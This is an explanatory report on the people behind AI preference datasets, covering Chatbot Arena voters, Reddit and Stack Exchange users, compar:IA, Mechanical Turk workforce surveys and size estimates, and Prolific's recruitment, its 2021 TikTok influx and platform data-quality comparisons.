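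Prompt topics are the best evidence that Arena voters are unusually technical. Caoui sorted English-language Arena prompts into the categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT and found that 21% were about maths or coding. The share was 25% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, compared with 12% and 5.1% in ChatGPT conversations. Arena users therefore asked about maths and code two to three times as often as ChatGPT users did.

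The share of prompts counted as coding depends heavily on which conversations are included and how they are classified. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classes 26% of prompts from mid-2025 as coding, whereas Caoui's figure for almost the same months is 13%. LMArena included all languages and let a prompt belong to several categories, while Caoui included only English conversations and gave each a single topic. LMArena also reports a sharp fall in prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, which it attributes mostly to switching to a stricter classifier.

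Even a perfect classifier of prompts would not show who wrote them. A coding question may come from a professional programmer, a student with homework, or someone testing a new model. Arena's rankings by occupation have the same limitation because Arena bases them on prompts associated with a field, and a question about a lease is as likely to come from a tenant as from a lawyer.

Data from a rival service suggests that this matters. For *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the data company Scale AI matched more than 100,000 votes to voters' professions. The paper found that profession affected which models people preferred, and that topic alone didn't explain the effect. If the same is true on the Arena, reweighting its votes to match the topics ordinary users ask about would correct only part of the skew.

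Chiang and colleagues also report that votes surged when the Arena added new models or updated its ranking. People who turn up for a new model probably follow AI news. On this evidence, most Arena voters are probably keener on AI than the average chatbot user, and unusually many have technical interests. Their age, gender and education are unknown.

Voters are harder to study in newer data. The file LMSYS (2023) released had an anonymised user ID for each vote. The fields LMArena lists for its 2025 release include a session ID but no user ID, so someone who came back the next day looks like a new voter.

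### Reddit and Stack Exchange users

For Reddit, there is at least a probability sample of users. The Pew Research Center's 2021 telephone survey of American adults is close in time to the Stanford dataset, whose comments all predate 2023. It found that 18% of adults used Reddit:

| Group | Share who used Reddit |
|---|---|
| Men | 23% |
| Women | 12% |
| Aged 18–29 | 36% |
| Aged 65 or over | 3% |
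| College graduates | 26% |
| No education beyond high school | 9% |

About 66% of American Reddit users were men, given roughly equal numbers of men and women in the population. But the survey counted anyone who had ever used Reddit, and many users read without voting. Nobody has measured how voting habits differ between men and women on the site. If the men were twice as likely to vote as the women, they would make up 79% of voters, and if they were half as likely, they would make up 49%.

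The survey also covers only Americans and doesn't separate Reddit users by forum. The dataset draws on a forum for bakers and another for people with car trouble, which are unlikely to have the same mix of regulars. Pew's figures are good evidence that few of the voters were over 65, since so few people of that age used Reddit, but they are weak evidence about the balance of men and women in any one forum.

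Stack Overflow's annual developer survey is the usual proxy for Stack Exchange voters. More than 70,000 people answered in 2022, of whom over 90% were men and about 5% were women. Stack Overflow advertised this opt-in survey largely on its own site, so frequent visitors were the most likely to see it. This skew is less of a problem for studying voters than it would be for studying all programmers, because frequent visitors are also the most likely to vote.

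Stack Exchange's rules narrow the group further. Users have traditionally needed 15 reputation points to upvote an answer, and they normally earn those points by posting something that others upvote. Existing voters therefore have some say in who joins them, and people who read the site but never post cannot vote. Users without enough points can still accept an answer to their own question.

Stack Overflow's voters are very likely to be overwhelmingly male programmers. The survey has little bearing on the network's sites about cooking or English grammar, so its figures shouldn't be applied to a dataset that mixes all these sites.

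### compar:IA has no demographic data

The French government's compar:IA service collects no personal details about its voters, so Termignon and colleagues can only use the language of prompts to guess where users live. By February 2026, 89% of prompts were in French and 9% in English.

Natural science, technology and education made up 32% of the topics, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect heavy use in schools. They also expect work-related prompts to be under-represented, because the service publishes prompts and people are reluctant to submit confidential ones.

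"French people using AI" analyses 175,000 of these conversations. Its title is too broad, since the conversations come from people who visited a government comparison site, many of them perhaps during a lesson. The organisers surveyed the people who requested access to the data and received 25 replies, mostly from academics. They have published no similar survey of voters, but are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds and familiarity with AI.

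Later releases don't fill the gap. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which has 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, so voters judged at most about a third of the turns. In 19% of the votes with a clear winner, the voter had also chosen which two models to compare, so voters' interests affected which models they judged as well as how they judged them.

### Jokes on Reddit, refusals on the Arena

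If nobody knows who the voters are, researchers can still examine what they chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to do this without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses data using a few features at a time. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair.
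3. A language model looked at pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model tested the description on up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only features whose descriptions held up.
4. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the results concern taste and judgement. The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. They also checked the features against the Community Alignment dataset, where some annotators had explained their choices. The explanation matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

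On Reddit, slang and informal language raised a comment's chance of winning by 7 percentage points. Offering anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance raised it by 10, and answering with a joke instead of advice raised it by only 3. Annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM, by contrast, tended to reject jokes and informality.

Refusing the user's request had the largest effect on the Arena, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that the refusals were often appropriate, while the winning answer was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

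The Reddit, Arena and Anthropic datasets reward different things, and a developer who mixes them will train on contradictory signals. But the datasets differ in more than who voted, so their different preferences don't show that Reddit users are jokers, Arena users are reckless, or Anthropic's workers were serious and careful.

### Different voters or different questions?

Movva and colleagues write the process behind a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

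P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and answers)

Voters' tastes enter through the third term, and so do the instructions they received. All three terms vary from one dataset to another.

Differences in prompts alone can make refusals win far more often in one dataset than in another. Suppose all voters have the same tastes and prefer a refusal 80% of the time when a request is dangerous, but only 10% of the time when it is harmless. Refusals would then win 66% of votes in a dataset where 80% of the requests are dangerous, and 17% in one where only 10% are. A reader who saw only these totals would think that two very different groups had voted.

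This can't fully explain the real Arena result, because many of the rejected refusals were responses to toxic requests. However, Arena voters write the prompts themselves. Someone who asks for sexual role-play presumably wants it and is annoyed by a refusal, while a visitor who would have approved of the refusal never sees that conversation. The votes against refusals come disproportionately from people who make such requests and may not reflect what most Arena users think.

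Anthropic's red-teamers also wrote harmful prompts, but as part of their job. Their instructions were to pick the more harmful reply, and the published dataset lists the other as preferred. An Arena voter doing the same work might have produced the same labels.

The answers also differ, because people wrote Reddit's comments and language models from 2022 or earlier wrote the replies in HH-RLHF. Readers may enjoy a witty stranger's joke and dislike an early chatbot's without having a fixed opinion about jokes. Moderators of some stricter forums, such as the one for historians, also remove jokes, so voters there have few to choose.

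PRISM and Community Alignment show the effect of the answers more directly, because both gave contributors the same instruction to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the subject at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content. If both answers recommended the same hotel, for example, PRISM's contributors could hardly express a preference between luxury and budget travel.

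Movva and colleagues also give an example where knowing about the annotators prevents a mistake. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. No such information exists about Arena and Reddit voters to correct a mistaken first impression.

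To separate changes in voting from changes in the models, Chen and colleagues compared votes over time on the same pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17% over the whole period, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among votes from the same network addresses, it rose by 1.9 points a month, so a changing crowd can't be the whole explanation. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The public log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues had to use labels for language, difficulty and subject to allow for changes in the questions.

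In a small comparison of Arena voters with other judges, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same prompts and answers from 160 randomly chosen Arena contests. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90%. Unlike the voters, the students were told to check facts with a search engine, so some of the gap between these agreement rates may come from the task rather than the people.

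## Surveys of the Mechanical Turk workforce

Researchers know far more about Mechanical Turk workers, who supplied most of HH-RLHF's comparisons, than about the people who vote on Chatbot Arena. Researchers surveyed these workers many times before Amazon closed the site in September 2026. Amazon published no profile of its workforce and kept workers' contact details confidential, so outsiders had no practical way to sample from the full list, as the Pew Research Center explained in 2016. Researchers instead posted questionnaires on the site as paid tasks, so every survey describes only workers who noticed the task and were willing to do it for a few cents.

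### American women and Indian men

At first, Amazon paid cash only to workers with an American bank account and gave everyone else gift cards. Between 70% and 80% of workers in early surveys were American. Then Amazon began paying Indian workers in rupees, and their share of the workforce grew quickly. Ross, Irani and colleagues (2010), in *Who are the Crowdworkers?*, combined their own 2009 surveys with two older ones and found that the Indian share rose from 5% in November 2008 to 36% a year later.

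Ipeirotis's *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* reports a similar result from February 2010. Of 1,000 workers from 66 countries, 46.8% lived in the United States and 34.0% in India. The abstract gives these as "approximately 50%" and "40%", which overstates India's share by six points.

In Ross and colleagues' last survey, 63% of the American workers were women and 66% of the Indian workers were men. The Americans were 35 on average and the Indians 26. Among the Indians, 27% said they sometimes or always needed the money to make ends meet, compared with 14% of the Americans. As more Indians joined, the whole workforce became younger, poorer and more male.

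Ross and colleagues attribute these changes to the growth of the Indian group, not to a change among Americans. Their table doesn't fully support this, because the share of men among American workers also rose, from 28% to 37% in the same year. Ipeirotis, who ran the 2008 survey, paid a different amount and may have worded the task differently, which may explain part of that rise.

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) ran a much larger survey for *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a 30-second questionnaire every 15 minutes, paid five cents per response, and let each worker answer at most once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. By then 75% of workers were American and 16% Indian. Amazon had restricted sign-ups from outside the US in 2012, which probably explains much of the fall in India's share.

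Women made up 51% of the workers overall and 55% of the Americans, while men were the majority in most other countries. The overall gender balance therefore depended on the time of day, because the share of Americans changed. About 90% of the people answering around midnight in London were American, compared with about 45% at ten in the morning, when it was mid-afternoon in India and before dawn in most of the United States.

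Because workers could answer repeatedly, Difallah and colleagues could check which groups were more likely to take part. The odds of answering in a given month were 46% higher for Indian workers than for other workers, so the researchers put India's true share at 10–14% instead of 16%. They found no significant difference by gender, income or household size. This check uses only people who answered at least once, so it would miss a group that ignored the survey.

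CloudResearch, a company through which researchers posted tasks on Mechanical Turk, published figures for later years. Its *Who Uses Amazon MTurk?* (2020) reports that American workers resembled the US population in gender, race and income but were younger. The company also reports that from 2016 to 2020 the workforce became more like the population on everything it tracked except age, though workers still differed in education. CloudResearch was describing a product it sold, but the direction of the change is plausible. Difallah and colleagues had found a median household income of $47,000 among American workers, against $57,000 nationally.

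### Catching the same worker twice

In 2015 Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers, but a registered worker may have done one task years ago and never returned. To estimate how many workers were actually available, researchers used capture-recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that were caught the first time. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's ID number serves as the mark.

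Suppose 50 workers answer a survey in April and 40 answer it in June, and 10 of the June group had also answered in April. A quarter of the June group is familiar, so April's 50 workers were probably about a quarter of the pool, which makes 200 people. The general formula is:

pool size ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

Difallah and colleagues had 2,812 respondents in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, with 593 in both months, which gives 13,410 workers.

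The formula assumes that nobody leaves. If half of April's 50 workers quit and newcomers replace them, only about five of June's 40 will be from April's group, and the formula gives 400 instead of 200. Difallah and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where comparing months further apart gave larger estimates. They calculated from this pattern that half the workers left every 404 days. After they allowed for departures, their average estimate was about 12,000 workers.

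The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer, and this matters far more. If 100 keen workers in a workforce of 1,000 each have a 50% chance of answering each month, and the other 900 have a 5% chance, about 95 people answer each month. About 27 answer in both months, and 25 of those are keen. Because the same keen workers tend to answer both times, the formula gives 95 × 95 / 27, or about 330 workers, a third of the real number.

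In the real survey, too many people answered once, and too many answered almost every month, for it to be plausible that all workers were equally likely to answer. Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to how often people took part. From that curve, they estimated that 78% of all workers never answered in 28 months. The 39,461 people who did answer would be the other 22%, which gives a total of about 178,800 workers.

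That total depends on the shape of the curve for people who never appeared, about whom there are no data. A method that needs fewer assumptions gives a lower bound of 97,579, and a model with three types of worker gives 125,000 to 130,000. "At least 100,000" is therefore safer than any exact figure. The total also counts everyone who was on the site at any point in 28 months. Over that period, a stable pool that loses half its members every 404 days takes in newcomers equal to about one and a half times its size, so even a total of 178,800 implies only about 70,000 people at once.

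Difallah and colleagues also estimate that about 2,450 workers were available "at any given time". They multiplied 178,800 by the average chance that a worker answered the survey in a given month. The result is better understood as the number who would take a five-cent survey in a month than as the number logged in at any moment.

### Why a requester reached so few of them

In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (2015), Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues applied capture-recapture to the records of seven university laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia. The records covered 33,408 workers and 114,460 completed sessions from January 2012 to March 2015. In any three months, the average laboratory drew on about 7,300 workers, or 1.5% of all registered workers. All seven together could reach about 11,800. About 26% of workers left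 each quarter, so half were gone after seven months.

Difallah and colleagues call 7,300 a severe underestimate because the formula fails when some workers are keen and others reluctant. Stewart and colleagues had noticed that some people appeared unusually often, but removing everyone who appeared in at least 10 of the 13 quarters raised their joint estimate only from 11,800 to 12,400. The remaining workers could still differ greatly in how active they were, so this doesn't settle whether the estimate is too low.

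Stewart and colleagues' own paper includes a case that supports the criticism. In spring 2015, two researchers ran large surveys at the same time and received answers from 11,126 different American workers within about six weeks. One survey had 9,950 participants and the other had 3,014. The overlap of 1,839 people gives a population estimate of about 16,300. A requester with a big enough task could evidently reach more than 7,300 people.

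The disagreement is partly about whom to count. Difallah and colleagues count everyone who might ever take a task, including people who would take one only once in several years. Stewart and colleagues count the workers a laboratory could expect to reach within a few months, which is more relevant to someone collecting preference comparisons.

Stewart and colleagues estimated that larger batches of work drew on a larger pool of workers, from 3,400 for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. Better pay did not enlarge the pool, which they estimated at 8,400 for the lowest hourly rates and 6,200 for the highest. A likely explanation is that the most active workers watch for new tasks and fill the places before others see them, especially when the pay is good. A small, well-paid labelling job would then go mostly to the site's regulars, which fits Anthropic's experience of getting 80%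 of its early data from about 20 people.

Those regulars also worked for many researchers. Of the workers in the seven laboratories' records, 36% had worked for more than one laboratory. The Pew Research Center (2016) cites a survey of 291 workers in which the median respondent had taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. Two datasets from Mechanical Turk may therefore share contributors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between datasets from two separate groups.

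### Turk workers and the American public

*Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, 2012) compares 551 American workers, surveyed in early 2010, with several other samples. The right-hand column below comes from the American National Election Studies, which interviewed a probability sample of about 2,300 people face to face.

| | Turk workers, 2010 | American public, 2008 |
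|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 55% |
| Average age | 32 | 47 |
| Average years of education | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Median income | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| Black | 4% | 12% |
| Never married | 51% | 26% |
| No religion | 42% | 27% |
| Average ideology (7 is strongly conservative) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Favour universal health care | 48% | 51% |
| Favour a prescription drug benefit for seniors | 64% | 80% |
| Favour a citizenship process for illegal immigrants | 38% | 49% |

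The largest gap is in age, which probably accounts for part of the gaps in income and marriage. Surveying people online doesn't explain the age gap, because an internet panel recruited through random telephone calls had an average age of 50.

The workers were clearly more liberal than the public, but they were less supportive of a citizenship process for illegal immigrants and of a drug benefit for older people, both of which liberals usually favour. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the surveys were about two years apart, with a national argument over health care in between. Even so, someone who knew only that the workers leaned left would have guessed wrong on both questions. The same caution applies to guessing what a young or liberal pool prefers in AI answers.

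Pew's February 2016 survey produced a similar profile. Quartz's *Low-paying crowdsourced jobs are attracting a lot of young, college-educated Americans* reports that over 88% of the 3,370 American workers surveyed were under 50 and about half had a college degree. Vice's *Fifty Percent of Mechanical Turk Workers Have College Degrees, Study Finds* adds that 77% were white and that 74% had household incomes of $75,000 or less, compared with 47% of working adults. Pew concluded that the workers differed from both Americans in general and working adults.

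Weighting can remove some of these differences. Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016), in *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, compared workers with participants in the 2012 election study. Adjusting for a few easily measured traits removed much but not all of the gap in political attitudes. Age, religion and education predict political opinions fairly well, but they may be much worse at predicting whether someone likes long or blunt answers.

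Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such samples are good enough. Berinsky and colleagues argue that they are good enough for experiments. An experimenter assigns participants to groups at random and compares the groups, so a young and liberal pool distorts the result only if young or liberal people respond differently to what is being tested. When Berinsky and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to repeat three earlier experiments, they got results very similar to the originals. They also point out that the usual alternatives were worse. More than half of the recent American experiments in three leading political science journals had used students, local volunteers or people from temp agencies.

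The legal scholar Dan Kahan objected that the workforce was "not a picture of America", mainly because it had too few conservatives, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The shortage mattered for Kahan's research, which examined how ideology affects reasoning. Berinsky and colleagues accept a version of this point. They advise caution wherever older or more conservative people may respond differently, and note that a study may need a very large sample to include enough of them.

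The argument from experiments gives little support to preference datasets, because a reward model learns what contributors chose on average, not the difference between two randomly assigned groups. The argument holds for narrower questions, such as whether changing the instructions changes people's choices.

### What a requester's filters did to the pool

Few requesters opened their tasks to everyone. The site let them set conditions, and each condition changed who could take part.

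Restricting a task to Americans in November 2009 would have raised the share of women among eligible workers from 52% to 63% and the average age from about 32 to 35, based on Ross and colleagues' figures. It would also have excluded Indian workers, who made up more than a third of the workforce.

The approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted. The site's default minimum was 95%, which Ross and colleagues switched off to reach as many people as possible. A lenient threshold made little difference to the joint reach of Stewart and colleagues' laboratories, which fell from 11,800 to 10,900 when they counted only American workers on tasks that required an approval rate above 80%. Stricter thresholds can exclude newcomers over a few rejections. A worker with two rejections in 50 tasks has a rate of 96% and fails a 98% minimum, while a worker with 5,000 tasks can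 have 100 rejections and still pass.

Some requesters also required a minimum number of approved tasks. For *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022), a dataset of 20,000 questions and answers for testing AI systems, Amazon researchers required workers to be in the United States and to have an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 5,000 approved tasks. The dataset contains no preference comparisons, but the researchers surveyed the workers who wrote it, and the results show who passes such filters.

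The last condition, 5,000 completed tasks, was hard to meet. In Ipeirotis's survey, workers tended to complete between 20 and 100 tasks a week. At 50 a week, a worker needs almost two years to reach 5,000, and by Difallah and colleagues' estimate about 70% of workers have left by then. Busy workers get there sooner and probably stay longer, so the condition favours people who treat the site as a regular job.

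In total, 516 people wrote questions for Mintaka and 400 of them answered the survey, a response rate of 78%. Their answers differ from the general picture of American Turk workers in two ways:

- **Gender:** 58% were men, whereas Difallah and colleagues had found 45% among Americans. Non-response is not a believable explanation, because practically all of the 116 people who didn't answer would have to be women to bring the figure down to 45%.
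- **Age:** only 2% were between 18 and 24. In Difallah and colleagues' survey, which included other countries, about 20% of workers were born after 1990 and so were at most in their mid-twenties.

The requirement of 5,000 approved tasks probably explains much of the shortage of young adults, since few people could have reached that number soon after turning 18. The surplus of men is harder to explain. The topics, which included sports, video games and politics, may have attracted more men, or the workforce may have changed since 2017. In either case, a survey of the whole site was a poor predictor of who would contribute to a particular dataset.

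The Mintaka workers otherwise resembled those in other Mechanical Turk surveys. About 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 32% of the public, and Black workers (7%) and Hispanic workers (6%) were underrepresented. Sen and colleagues also limited each worker to one task for each combination of topic and question type, for a maximum of 72. Workers completed about seven tasks each on average. The limit prevented a handful of people from writing most of the dataset, which happened in several preference collections.

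Anthropic also required its Turk workers to hold Amazon's Masters badge, while the laboratories in Stewart and colleagues' study admitted workers without it. None of the badge-holders in Anthropic's survey were aged 18 to 24, which is close to Mintaka's 2%. But the two projects also differed in their tasks, pay and dates, so these figures can't isolate the badge's effect.

### The closure in 2026

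Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and became a standard research tool within a decade. Stewart and colleagues found 5,950 works from 2014 on Google Scholar that mentioned it. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the site permanently on 30 September (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). The closure also removed Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that developers used to have people label or check data.

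Amazon gave no specific reason for shutting down Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). In TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*, Krista Pawloski, a data worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, said that some people were still doing the work full time.

Researchers can no longer survey the workforce or repeat a labelling task with the same pool. They must rely on existing surveys to learn who was available when Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. CloudResearch's figures from 2020 and the Mintaka survey from 2022 are among the closest in time. Requesters who need new data have to recruit elsewhere. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models.

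## Prolific's participants and comparisons between platforms

Prolific opened in 2014, has its headquarters in London, and serves both universities and businesses. It decides who may join and tests them first. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that Amazon did little to screen Mechanical Turk workers beyond recording how often requesters rejected their work.

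### From the waiting list to a study

Most participants discover the site through word of mouth and social media, according to Prolific. In its early years the company also used campus flyers and a referral scheme, which it ended in March 2019. Someone who wants to join now goes through these steps:

1. **Waiting list.** Applicants give some personal details and wait. Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* explains that this is not a queue. The company invites people according to which demographic groups and skills researchers currently need, so some get in within hours and others wait for months or longer.
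2. **Identity check.** Prolific compares the applicant's date of birth, country and gender with official documents. Under Prolific's *Verification and onboarding guide*, a mismatch leads to a permanent ban.
3. **Quality checks.** New participants face more than 50 identity and behavioural checks. Only 55% pass, as Sinha (2025), in *Prolific in 2025*, reports.
4. **Profile questions.** Participants answer questions about themselves without knowing which answers will matter later, which makes it harder to lie one's way into a study. Researchers can choose from more than 300 filters based on such details.
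5. **Choosing a study.** Participants see the studies they qualify for, along with the pay and expected time, and decide whether to take part.

The pool therefore depends on what Prolific's customers want as well as on who applies. Sinha doesn't describe the 45% who fail the checks. Many may be careless or dishonest, but some may struggle with the technology, and those people would be missing from every study on the site.

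Participants must be adults living in a country Prolific accepts. Its list of 36 countries consists of Brazil, Croatia and 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. India, which once supplied over a third of Mechanical Turk's workers, isn't on the list. The list may be out of date, since Osbourne (2026) announced five new countries in *What's New* in April 2026, and the two she named, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, are also missing.

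Osbourne put Prolific's pool at more than 245,000 people who had taken part in a study in the previous 90 days. Prolific's *What's New*, a later update from around May 2026, gives more than 290,000 and reports that the number in Brazil had grown more than sixfold. Neither update breaks the total down by age, sex or education. An older update describes the United States and Britain as Prolific's largest pools.

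### What a "representative sample" matches

For studies of the American or British public, Prolific offers a "representative sample" of at least 300 people at no extra charge. The standard version matches the population on age, sex and ethnicity. Other versions replace ethnicity with political party or region.

Prolific's standard representative sample sets quotas for 50 combinations of age band (five), sex (two) and ethnic group (five). The quotas are based on census figures, and Prolific fills them mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. This makes it an opt-in quota sample, not a probability sample. Within each combination, people who use the site often and respond quickly are more likely to get a place.

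The categories are also broad. The oldest band is "55+", so people in their late fifties could fill it. The ethnic groups are White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, with no separate group for Hispanic Americans, so the quotas can't ensure that enough of them take part. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* shows the effect in a survey called AIMS, which used the "representative sample" option to survey 1,510 Americans in late 2024. Only 8% were Hispanic, against 19% in the census, and 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of American adults.

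Prolific acknowledges that these samples match only selected traits and says it plans to add education and socio-economic status. Small groups are also a problem. A combination of traits found in 0.2% of the population would account for 0.6 of a person in a sample of 300. Prolific rounds this up to one, so a single participant represents the whole group.

PRISM, which recruited its 1,500 crowdworkers on Prolific, included census-matched samples from both countries.

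### The TikTok wave of July 2021

On 23 July 2021 Sarah Frank, who had just finished high school in Florida, posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money on the side. It had 4.1 million views within a month, according to MyJoyOnline's *A teenager on TikTok disrupted thousands of scientific studies*. In Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) estimates that the video brought in about 30,000 new participants, most of them women in their twenties.

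Until then, Prolific had not balanced samples by demographic group unless researchers asked for it. Women had given about half of the responses on the site. Their share rose as high as 75% for a few days, according to co-founder Phelim Bradley, quoted in Breezy Scroll's *Teen disrupts several scientific studies with one TikTok video*. One researcher's respondents were 91% women, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), which also reports Bradley's estimate that the video disrupted about 4,600 studies, around a third of those active at the time. He thought researchers could salvage the vast majority.

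A member of a Stanford laboratory reported that Prolific's American pool had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000, and that women made up perhaps 85% of participants in many of the lab's studies. The increase of 40,000 exceeds Prolific's figure of 30,000 sign-ups worldwide. The lab may have checked the pool size on a different date, or other people may have joined for other reasons.

The episode comes close to a natural experiment in recruitment. The website and the kinds of task on offer stayed much the same while one channel suddenly brought in far more people. Bradley's percentages are enough to estimate how much of the data the newcomers supplied. If women still gave half of the existing participants' responses, and w is the share of newcomers' responses that came from women, then:

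newcomers' share of responses = (0.75 − 0.50) / (w − 0.50)

If all the newcomers were women, they supplied half of all responses at the peak. If 90% were women, the newcomers supplied 62.5%. Any lower percentage of women would mean that newcomers supplied an even larger share, so at least half of the site's data in those few days probably came from people who had only just heard of it. In the study with 91% women, the same calculation gives at least 82%.

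The newcomers were inexperienced as well as young and female, so a researcher whose results changed in August 2021 couldn't tell which of these traits caused the change. These figures also don't show how much anyone's results changed, since men and women answer many questions alike.

Prolific apologised to researchers and credited its fees to them if their studies since 24 July had less than 25% men, so a study with 70% women would not have qualified. It temporarily made representative samples free and let researchers filter participants by the date they joined. Researchers could also require participants to have at least 20 earlier submissions, which roughly restored the mid-July participant pool. Charalambides warned that both filters could leave researchers with more practised participants.

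The waiting list followed on 25 October. In *We’re introducing a waitlist for new participants* (2021), Charalambides said it was meant to give every participant enough studies, and didn't mention demographic balance. Prolific now gives both reasons.

A similar wave today could change which AI models appear to be best. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an open preference dataset. In it, 23,404 Prolific participants in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, held the same conversation with two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then judged them on five questions, such as which was the overall winner. Prolific recruited the participants in 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics.

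Participants' preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

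All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to balanced groups of participants and so benefits from evidence that balance matters. But the data are public, so others can check the result. Older people who use Prolific may be more at ease with technology than others their age, in which case the gap between young and old could be wider in the general public than in HUMAINE.

HUMAINE also spreads the work much more evenly than the early paid datasets did. Its 119,890 judgements, at five per conversation, come to about 23,980 conversations, or roughly one per participant. (People could take part more than once, so some of the 23,404 may be the same person counted again.)

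### Attention, honesty and competing interests

Several research teams have given the same questionnaire to people on different platforms, to see who reads the questions, follows instructions and tells the truth. Some of these researchers worked for the platforms they were comparing.

Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2022) compared platforms in two studies, reported in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*. Without any quality filters, only Prolific did well on every measure. With filters, both Prolific and CloudResearch did well, while Mechanical Turk's data remained "alarmingly low" in quality. The worst answers came from Turk workers who called the site their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it. A worker's approval rating, the usual filter, did not predict quality.

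The study without filters set off a dispute. Four of the five authors had ties to Prolific, including its founder, as the rival firm's researchers Litman, Moss and colleagues, in *Comparing Data Quality on CloudResearch to Prolific*, objected. They had two main complaints about the first version of the paper:

- **Filters:** Peer and colleagues had switched off CloudResearch's quality tools. CloudResearch recruited from Mechanical Turk and added its own screening, so without those tools the study had in effect tested Mechanical Turk twice.
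- **Pay:** The paper listed £1.50 for Prolific participants and $1.50 for the others. At the exchange rate of the day, Prolific's participants would have earned 28% more.

CloudResearch repeated the study with its approved participants and reported better results than Prolific's. Peer and colleagues then added a study with filters. According to Prolific's page of the same title, they required participants on every platform to have at least 100 earlier submissions and a 95% approval rating, and also used CloudResearch's option to block low-quality workers. They renamed the first study's CloudResearch group "MTurk(CR)", largely conceding the complaint about filters.

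Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, had no ties to any platform and ran their comparison partly because of this dispute. They recruited 2,729 American adults from four paid platforms and a pool of university students. Participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions, remember what they had read and give meaningful answers. They calculated that each good response cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics, a survey company that buys participants from other firms.

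For the largest recent test, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 people from 10 platforms. Companies with their own pool of participants, like Prolific, had better data than those that also bring in outside participants, and marketplaces that combine many suppliers did worst. Prolific funded the study, two of the authors work there and a third used to advise it, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Within weeks, Osbourne was using the results to promote the company. The ranking is plausible because it fits what Douglas and colleagues found, but the size of Prolific's lead needs an independent check.

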